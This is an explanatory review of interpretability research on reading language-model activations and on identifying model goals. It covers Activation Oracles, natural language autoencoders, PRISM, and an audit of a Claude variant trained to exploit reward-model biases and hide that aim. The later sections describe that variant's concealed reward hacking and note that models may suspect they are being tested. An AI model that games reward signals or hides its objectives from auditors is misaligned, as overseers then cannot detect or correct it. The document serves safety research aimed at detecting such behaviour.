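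An *activation-to-text reader* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. When it writes a sentence about two customers and two remedies, it will usually assign the remedies to customers, even if the activation doesn't record who gets what. A list that left out this pairing would make the omission obvious. A fluent statement that the activation doesn't support is called a *confabulation*.

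### Asking questions about an activation

The first models used to translate activations into sentences had no special training for the task. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers insert an activation into a prompt and let the model that produced it continue the text. LatentQA, from the same year, instead trains a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to many more kinds of question in *Activation Oracles*, hoping to produce a general-purpose activation reader.

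To use an Activation Oracle, a researcher records activations from the model under study, called the target model. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive opinion. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

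new activation = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so *v* = (0, 20) is rescaled to (0, 5) before being added, and the result is (3, 9). Using *v* = (0, 2) gives the same result. The oracle therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length. It can detect that "fair" is stronger than "refund", but not that both are twice as strong as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

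- Answering questions about an assistant's instructions, using activations from its conversations. This is the original LatentQA data.
- Answering yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for instance whether a statement is true.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the recorded activations. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

They then tested the oracles on information that was absent from the input text. In one test, Gemma 2 9B had been given extra training to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four such tests. Variety in training helped, since oracles trained on all three tasks performed best in ten of the twelve combinations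 of model and test.

Success on secret words is important because an oracle can answer many easier questions without examining anything the target model has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. The oracle reconstructs the text around the activation and answers from the reconstruction. This is a serious problem for compound descriptions because the oracle is itself a language model. If it recovers the words "fair" and "refund" separately, it can combine them and answer that the customer should get an amount in proportion to the loss. That answer would be the oracle's interpretation of the phrase, not the target model's.

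Cases where the target model misinterprets a description could show whether a reader detects the model's interpretation or only reconstructs the description. For example, when a policy covers twenty kinds of customer, a model sometimes gives a customer the remedy from the neighbouring entry. A reader that detects the model's interpretation should report that remedy, while one that only reconstructs the policy would report the correct one.

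The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model is trying to be fair can say yes because that is a reasonable guess about a refund letter. When Anthropic's researchers trained their own question-answering readers, rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by up to ten per cent. One reader, asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends better conversational data, activations from several layers and tokens, and a stronger injection, but predicts that these changes will only partly solve the problems.

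### A round trip through text

Question-answering readers need training examples with known answers, but nobody has a list of everything an activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The *activation verbaliser* (AV) receives one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) produces an activation from that description alone.

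If *h* is the original activation and *z* the description, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose requests for fairness produce the activation (1, 0), requests for brevity produce (0, 1), and the two are equally common. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) from the descriptions, the squared error is 0.08 for each and the FVE is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84.

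Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the copies cannot do the task at first. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

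In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The warm start was necessary because, without it, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

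An NLA can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty data and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

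### Steering by editing the description

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA suggested that it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits in the description with references to mice, and calculated

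edit vector = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Adding this vector with enough strength at the end of the first line made the model finish with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though a similar replacement worked in the smaller Haiku 3.5.

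A vector made from text about mice might simply promote the word "mouse", without changing any plan. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that contained no number for the model to copy. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

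The same technique could test binding. A researcher could take the description of an activation from the refund instruction, swap "older" and "younger", and add the resulting vector. If the letter then offered the refund to the younger customer, promoting particular words would not explain the change, because both descriptions contain the same words.

### Which claims to believe

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide the descriptions into claims, and checked each against the text. The rates depended heavily on how specific the claims were. The examples in this table show roughly what each kind would be for the refund instruction:

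| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about a customer complaint | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions an older customer | 28% |
| Detail | The letter must stay under 100 words | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors do little harm if the aim is to learn the general topic. They do much more harm for a compound description, because details such as "the older customer gets the refund" distinguish one instruction from another with the same theme.

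Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight. Recurrence is not independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to settle individual cases.

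These checks work only for claims about the text. Nobody can look up whether the model was really trying to settle the complaint quietly. The best available evidence on such claims concerns whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from this suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The rate at which descriptions mentioned a test generally changed in the expected direction, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16 per cent of cases in one coding test and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. These results support using NLAs to compare how much suspicion two situations arouse, but they don't show that any single description is right.

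### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

In 2026, researchers tested whether a high FVE guarantees that the descriptions are mostly true, as one might expect because training rewards reconstruction. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

The first experiments added harmless material to the descriptions. When every description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. When Claude instead added metaphors expressing a love of Carthage, removal took slightly longer. The love of Carthage remained in 9 per cent of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

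In the main experiment, they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. An advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, became a text claiming that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
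|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two readers ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning made the normal reader less accurate. In Anthropic's own NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so this drop in accuracy may not be general.

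A simple argument shows why the score allows this. Suppose a verbaliser and a reconstructor work perfectly, and let *s* be the operation that exchanges the words "refund" and "apology" in a text. A second verbaliser writes *s(z)* wherever the first writes *z*, and a second reconstructor undoes the exchange before rebuilding the activation. Exchanging the words twice restores the original text, so

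AR(s(s(z))) = AR(z)

and every reconstruction is the same as before. The loss is identical, but the second verbaliser now gives each customer the wrong remedy in every description. Any other consistent code would do equally well. The reconstruction error therefore cannot fix what the words mean, much as it could not decide whether an activation contained "fair" and "brief" or the single item "fair and brief". The warm start, and the penalty for moving away from it, have to do that.

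Anthropic's checks for hidden codes might not reveal such a swap. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, which is good evidence that the NLAs don't rely on peculiar wording. But a false description stays false when it is paraphrased or translated, and a reconstructor could still decode it. Editing the descriptions is a better check. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "refund" and "apology", so that it described a planned refund as an apology. A researcher who changed "apology" to "refund" would expect a refund, but the edit vector would push the model towards an apology.

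The false descriptions were probably not a perfect code. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor learned to use.

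The score also penalises the verbaliser very little for getting small but important differences wrong. Suppose the refund instruction and its reversed version produce activations of length one with a cosine of 0.98, and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5. The squared distance between the two activations is 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. If the reconstruction were otherwise perfect, naming the wrong customer for the refund would lower the FVE for that text by 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08. If the verbaliser left the pairing out and the reconstruction fell halfway between the two activations, the FVE would drop by only 0.02. A verbaliser with an FVE of 0.70 could therefore easily have lost the pairing.

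The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic's configuration specified. Nobody would deliberately start a reader on false descriptions in practice, so the experiment shows that reconstruction can succeed with false descriptions but doesn't measure how often ordinary readers are wrong. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims than even the normal Qwen reader, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The two readers had different target models and judges, but this comparison also gives no reason to choose a reader by its FVE.

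### Recovering a list of instructions

An NLA might describe the refund instruction as a request for a polite letter and leave out the word limit. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a reader to recover every instruction, constraint and prohibition as a separate item. The reader takes activations from layer 16 of Qwen3.5 9B at the last 128 tokens of the model's response. A learned map converts them into a form that can replace word embeddings, and a lightly adapted copy of the same model uses them to write the list. The reader receives no question and no text from the conversation.

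Training started with about 280,000 prompts and the list of instructions in each. Reinforcement learning followed, with a language model as judge and the reward

reward = coverage − 0.4 × unsupported share − length penalty

Coverage is the fraction of the true instructions that appear in the list. The unsupported share is the fraction of listed items with no basis in the prompt or the response. The length penalty is 0.15 for each item by which the list exceeds 1.5 times the true number of instructions or falls short of half that number.

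If the refund instruction is split into four demands, a list that recovers three of them and adds an invented one has a coverage of 0.75 and an unsupported share of 0.25, so its reward is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. A single item that mentions only the refund and the apology covers half the demands without inventing anything, but it is one item short of the minimum of two, for a reward of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. An item that offers the refund to the wrong customer should count as both a missed demand and an invented one, so this reward penalises binding errors directly, whereas NLA training penalises them only through the reconstruction.

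Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts of four kinds that were absent from its training. Half of the prompts contained either an aim that the model was meant to conceal or an instruction that someone had planted in material the model had to read. They also trained LatentQA and Activation Oracle readers for the same target model, and asked GPT-5.5 to infer the instructions from the response alone. The table gives average coverage:

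| Prompts | PRISM | Activation Oracle | LatentQA | GPT-5.5, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.977 | 0.898 | 0.767 | 0.919 |
| Behavioural constraints | 0.761 | 0.398 | 0.311 | 0.444 |
| Concealed aims | 0.646 | 0.417 | 0.366 | 0.461 |
| Planted instructions | 0.685 | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.536 | 0.442 | 0.590 |

PRISM's unsupported share was only 2 per cent, and LatentQA's was about the same. The Activation Oracle's was lower, at 0.6 per cent, but largely because it tended to give a single summary that covered only one or two instructions. PRISM leads both readers partly because it was trained on this exact task, and it already averaged 0.691 before reinforcement learning.

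GPT-5.5's results, in the last column, deserve more attention than the paper gives them. GPT-5.5 saw no activations, yet it recovered more instructions than either of the older readers. It scores poorly on reward, the paper's main comparison, only because of the length penalty. A reader of activations has to beat one that sees only the letter, and PRISM barely does so on simple requests, though it leads by a wide margin on behavioural constraints such as a required role or format. A reader can't tell from a 90-word letter that doesn't mention a lawsuit that the user set a limit of 100 words or banned the subject, so evidence of those demands has to come from elsewhere.

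Gressel and colleagues looked for that source by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt information available to its tokens. When they blocked attention from the response tokens to the prompt, average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538. Coverage stayed at 0.930 for simple requests but dropped to 0.481 for behavioural constraints. Replacing the user's message with a neutral placeholder lowered the average to 0.443. PRISM therefore uses both the text of the response and information that attention brings in from the prompt, which fits the evidence that models attend to constraints while generating text. How much each contributes is uncertain, because neither PRISM nor the target model was trained on conversations altered in these ways.

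PRISM also recovers instructions that the model refuses to follow. Qwen3.5 9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests in one public benchmark and with 9 of 300 prompts in another, which tests for deception. PRISM recovered 61.5 per cent of the instructions of concern in the first benchmark and 87.1 per cent in the second. A refusal often restates the request, which would make some of these instructions easy to recover. An item on PRISM's list means that the model received an instruction, but the model may not be acting on it.

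PRISM's 2 per cent is not comparable with the NLA's much higher rate of false claims, because PRISM reads 128 activations instead of one and the judge accepts any item that the prompt or the response supports. A sensible guess based on the letter therefore counts as correct even if the activations contain no sign of it. Qwen3.5 9B also wrote the reference lists, although people who checked 180 of their items found only one wrong and three partly wrong. Coverage was somewhat lower on other models, at 0.709 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.617 for Ministral 3 8B.

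In the refund letter example, a researcher could rule out guesses based on the response by using only the activations at the greeting, before the letter mentions a remedy. If swapping the customers in the instruction also swapped them in the list, the information could not have come from the letter. PRISM would probably need retraining for this test, since its coverage falls when it reads fewer than 128 tokens.

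### Reading at scale

NLAs require a lot of computation, which limits where companies can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing all thirty or so tokens of the refund instruction at a single layer would take around 15,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply an NLA to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computation, so a company could use them to choose which activations an NLA should describe, although it would then miss whatever those tools miss. An NLA's descriptions also don't show how the model computed something, so the researchers use other methods to study that and treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test.

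Demand for such tools is growing because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved much of its effort from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has already used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey thinks monitors that inspect a model's internals can catch problems that its outputs don't reveal, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

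## From a represented description to a goal the model pursues

PRISM recovers even instructions that a model refuses to follow, so its lists do not show what the model is aiming at. Three claims about the refund letter are easy to confuse. The first is that the model represents a fair refund, as it would when reading a news story about one. The second is that it represents the user's instruction to offer one. The third is that it aims to give one, meaning it would change its plans if they no longer led to a fair refund.

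Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the model represents a fair refund, a researcher could run the patching test that swaps "fair" for "full" on stories as well as instructions. To show that it represents the instruction to offer one, the researcher should keep "a fair refund" the same and vary its role, for instance by comparing "Offer the customer a fair refund" with "The shop offered the customer a fair refund". To show that the model aims at a fair refund, the researcher has to add an obstacle. Suppose £35 would be fair, but the shop's payment system rejects anything above £30. A model that aims at a fair refund should raise the problem with the user, whereas one that has only learned to write fair-sounding letters will offer £35 even though the customer won't receive it.

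### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) separates the search for a system's concepts from the search for its *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the customer receives a fair refund. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. A system can believe the proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes lead to very different behaviour.

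Finding the concepts a system represents is not enough to identify its goals. The concepts "kill" and "humans" may be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that represents a demographic group being refused loans may believe that this happens or may have it as a goal.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositions that are not, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dispositions in the weights. A model with a lasting disposition to treat customers fairly might show no sign of it in its activations while translating a recipe, so failing to find a goal in the activations at one moment is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

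The long-term aim he proposes is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For the refund letter, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the older customer receives a fair refund.
- Judgment (confidence 0.8): half the price is fair.
- Goal: offer half the price.

Philosophers mostly use two criteria to decide what an internal state represents. One is information, meaning what the state correlates with, which probes measure. The other is use, meaning what the state makes the system do, which steering and patching test. Chalmers notes that many philosophers think neither is enough alone. For desires, the usual criterion of use is that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

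Goals are harder to identify than beliefs about simple facts, because the same action can come from different combinations of belief and desire. A model that offers £20 for a £40 toaster may want to be fair and believe the toaster is two years old, or it may know the toaster is new and want to save the shop money.

Chalmers assesses four existing methods by how well they could find such attitudes:

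| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing (patching to locate stored facts) | Shows that a state affects the output | Tests one fact at a time, and has no established use for goals |
| Probes | Can detect whole propositions in simple settings | Someone must choose the proposition and know whether it is true |
| Sparse autoencoders | Produce an open-ended list | Mostly find concepts, with no clear way to identify attitudes |
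| Written reasoning | Comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often unfaithful and incomplete |

Researchers can use causal tracing to edit a fact so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted about a tower in Rome, so the edit has not given it a robust belief. Sparse autoencoders have a different problem because a behavior can occur without the matching concept. One published dictionary item is active when a model flatters the user, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, an item that is active whenever a model makes fair offers might reflect a habit, the concept of fairness or a goal.

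Natural language autoencoders and PRISM came later and write sentences, which can state attitudes directly, though not always correctly.

### Whether there are definite attitudes to find

Some critics say that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can use thinner notions of both that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target temperature. Other critics consider belief and desire too crude even for explaining people. Chalmers accepts that better categories may replace them, but expects that any useful explanation will still include something like goals and models of the world. He adds that an account of the algorithm might predict everything a system does, but people would struggle to follow it and it would not give the system's reasons.

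Looking only inside the model can also miss what a description refers to. If two shops faced different lawsuits but gave their assistants the same instruction, the activations could be identical even though "the lawsuit" referred to a different case in each shop. Chalmers suggests either including facts about the environment or settling for a description such as "the lawsuit the user has in mind".

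The most serious doubt is whether a model has any definite attitude when its answers change with the wording of the question. Chalmers compares this to "in-between believing", a philosophical term for neither quite believing something nor quite disbelieving it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda go further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), suggesting that the beliefs and goals of current models may be underdetermined, so that no fact settles which ones they have. Role-play is one source of ambiguity, because a model told to play a deceptive character may intend to deceive someone or may simply be following instructions about a story.

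For beliefs, this doubt can be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, or whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For every case they used 16 prompts, which variously asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could explain all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

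logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and each prompt has its own α and β. Suppose α is 0 and *z* is 0.8. If β is 2, the model says "yes" 94 per cent of the time, so its belief largely determines its decision. If β is 0.3, it says "yes" only 60 per cent of the time.

For the most capable models, the hidden number *z* inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, explaining roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. It predicted weaker models' answers much less well. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. A model's beliefs also changed as it reasoned, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to one conversation than to the model as a whole.

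This is good evidence that strong models have fairly definite beliefs about yes-or-no questions, at least in the interpretationist sense. It is weaker evidence about goals, because many of the prompts told the model which errors or payoffs to care about. Researchers could test goals in a similar way by using several refund decisions to estimate how much weight a model gives to fairness relative to cost, then checking whether the same weight predicts its decisions about late deliveries or broken promises.

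### A goal on a map

A simple navigation task shows how much representing a goal can differ from pursuing it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through grids with walls towards a goal square. They trained non-linear probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes usually found the goal, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

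On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. This doesn't show that the model followed that map, since about 87 per cent were the best on the real grid. The model's mistakes are more informative, because on average 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The model may often have been making sensible moves towards the wrong place. Some of these matches must be due to chance, however, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to any given square.

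The causal evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the goal or the model's position was different. Patching one layer at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the model chose its move. The researchers had therefore decoded information about the goal from a place where changing it did not redirect the model.

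The model also pursued a goal it had not been given. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games.

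Smith and colleagues propose testing for a goal by changing the circumstances. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned habit more than an attempt to change the owner's beliefs. For the refund letter, a researcher could change the toaster's age, the cause of the damage or the way the shop pays. A model that aims at fairness should adjust the amount or the plan even when its training is unlikely to have covered that combination of circumstances.

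### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

A goal is harder still to find when the model has learned to hide it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* includes an audit of a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to hide its goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models grade answers during training in place of human judges.

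The variant's developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The developers then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports that three of four research teams discovered the goal in the original blind test, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data.

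Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the variant and use different sets of tools. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the variant knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents.

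Anthropic reports that, without access to the variant's training data, the agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the goal that united them. In a typical win, the agent got the variant to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response included a reference to this as a known bias of reward models.

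The goal is a compound description because it relates many habits to the reward models that supposedly favour them, and a list of the habits leaves out that relation. However, the failure may be specific to this dictionary, since an earlier study found that auditing agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents.

The NLA might also have supplied the explanation itself. It started as a copy of the variant, so its weights contained what the variant had learned about the fictional study. It could have detected only "chocolate in a recipe" and added "known bias" from its own weights. In Chalmers's terms, it would then have reported a disposition in its weights as if it were active in the variant. However, NLAs for a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but not reward models. If those NLAs started from the same copy, information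 in the weights can't be the whole explanation.

A win rate of 12 to 15 per cent is more useful if a company can repeat the audit. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one win 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with at most 26 per cent without the NLA. But someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. It also gave no advantage when the agent could search only the text from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" led almost directly to the invented documents.

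Even a winning report leaves some doubt about whether the variant pursued one goal, because it could have learned 47 separate habits and also learned that reward models favour them. The five biases left out of the second stage can distinguish these possibilities, since we would expect the variant to act on them only if it was pursuing high scores.

### Pointing a model at a new goal

If researchers could find a model's goal, they might also be able to replace it. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this under the name "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The plan has three steps:

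1. Find the model's internal concept of what it should pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept.

The plan would solve the inner alignment problem, which is that training may produce a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth himself doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

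It also depends on two assumptions. One is that a model's concepts resemble human ones, because different minds that learn about the same world tend to arrive at the same useful summaries. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates this with a gas in a box. Collisions quickly make the movements of individual molecules unpredictable, until the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Any observer, human or not, would do best to describe the gas by these three quantities.

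Nothing singles out fairness so clearly. A reader's comment on Wentworth's update objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and that how people's values would change with reflection probably does too. Language models have an advantage here because they learn to predict human writing, which requires human concepts. But a concept of fairness that is good enough to predict what people write about it may not be good enough to act on.

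The concept may be too fuzzy, because training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires, and most writing about refunds concerns ordinary cases. A planning process looks for whatever scores highest, which may be an unusual case where the concept is wrong. If the model's concept of a fair refund depended mainly on whether the customer seemed satisfied, the highest-scoring plan might be a very persuasive letter offering £5. Wentworth suggests retargeting the model repeatedly during training and finding out by experiment which targets it can express well. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier than "human values". Repeated retargeting would let developers use the concept as it becomes more precise, but each time they would have to decide which more precise version they meant.

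The other assumption is that the model has a general search process that accepts different goals, much as a navigation app accepts different destinations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts this because a model cannot consider every possible plan. Most of the task is proposing a few good plans, so changing how the model chooses among them may achieve little. Mark Xu gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts are specific to winning. Those shortcuts would no longer help if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

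Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment more than on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People can also take on unfamiliar tasks, such as finding housing for thirteen guests at two days' notice, which suggests they have a search process that can take new goals. But he concedes that most people rarely use it and act mainly on habit. Shah accepts that a model could work as Wentworth describes, but expects real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training. *Searching for Search* adds that researchers don't yet know what counts as search in general, or which algorithms neural networks learn.

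The navigation experiment gives the idea little support. If GPT-OSS-20B had stored its destination in one place, patching that place should have redirected the model, but the researchers had to patch every layer. But these tests were preliminary, and the model could read the destination again from the prompt. Wentworth also wants to replace the overall goal that leads a system to take on tasks, whereas an ordinary instruction changes which task a chatbot works on.

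Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many other safety proposals will fail too, and the system may not be very dangerous. But a model could do serious harm through specialised skills without any general search. In his 2025 update, he still recommends retargeting the search and says it is a wide-open question how networks represent the structure of the world.

### A target with several parts

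Suppose both assumptions hold and researchers want a model to pursue "what the user would want on reflection". A sum of directions for "user", "want" and "reflection" would fit "what the user wants to reflect on" nearly as well. The target also has to give different results for different users, which a single direction may not be able to do.

Let *u* be 1 for a user who would prefer a longer letter on reflection and −1 for one who would prefer a shorter letter. Let *o* be 1 if the letter is longer and −1 if it is shorter. If the model represents the user and the letter separately, a direction can only give a weighted sum:

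score = au + bo

No direction can score the letters correctly for both users, because *b* must be positive for the longer letter to score higher for the first user and negative for the shorter letter to score higher for the second. The product *u* × *o* scores them correctly for both, since it is 1 when the letter suits the user and −1 when it doesn't. An MLP can compute such a product, and a direction could then read the result. But the search would have to trigger this computation for every plan it evaluates, so the researcher would need to find both the computation and the direction and connect them to the search.

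"On reflection" also needs a definite meaning. A user who bans any mention of the lawsuit might lift the ban after hearing that the customer has a right to know about it, then restore it after talking to a lawyer. Researchers would have to say what information the imagined user receives and who provides it. They would also have to exclude reflection that the model influences. Otherwise, the model could satisfy the target by persuading the user to be happy with a bad letter.

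Finally, the model has to treat the result as a goal. It could predict perfectly what a user would want on reflection and use the prediction only to avoid complaints. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same instruction from two users, one of whom has said earlier that they always regret hiding bad news from customers. If the model treats what the user would want as a goal, patching that representation from one user's run into the other's should change both how the model plans the letter and what it does when the plan fails, for example when the customer writes back to ask whether anyone is suing the shop.
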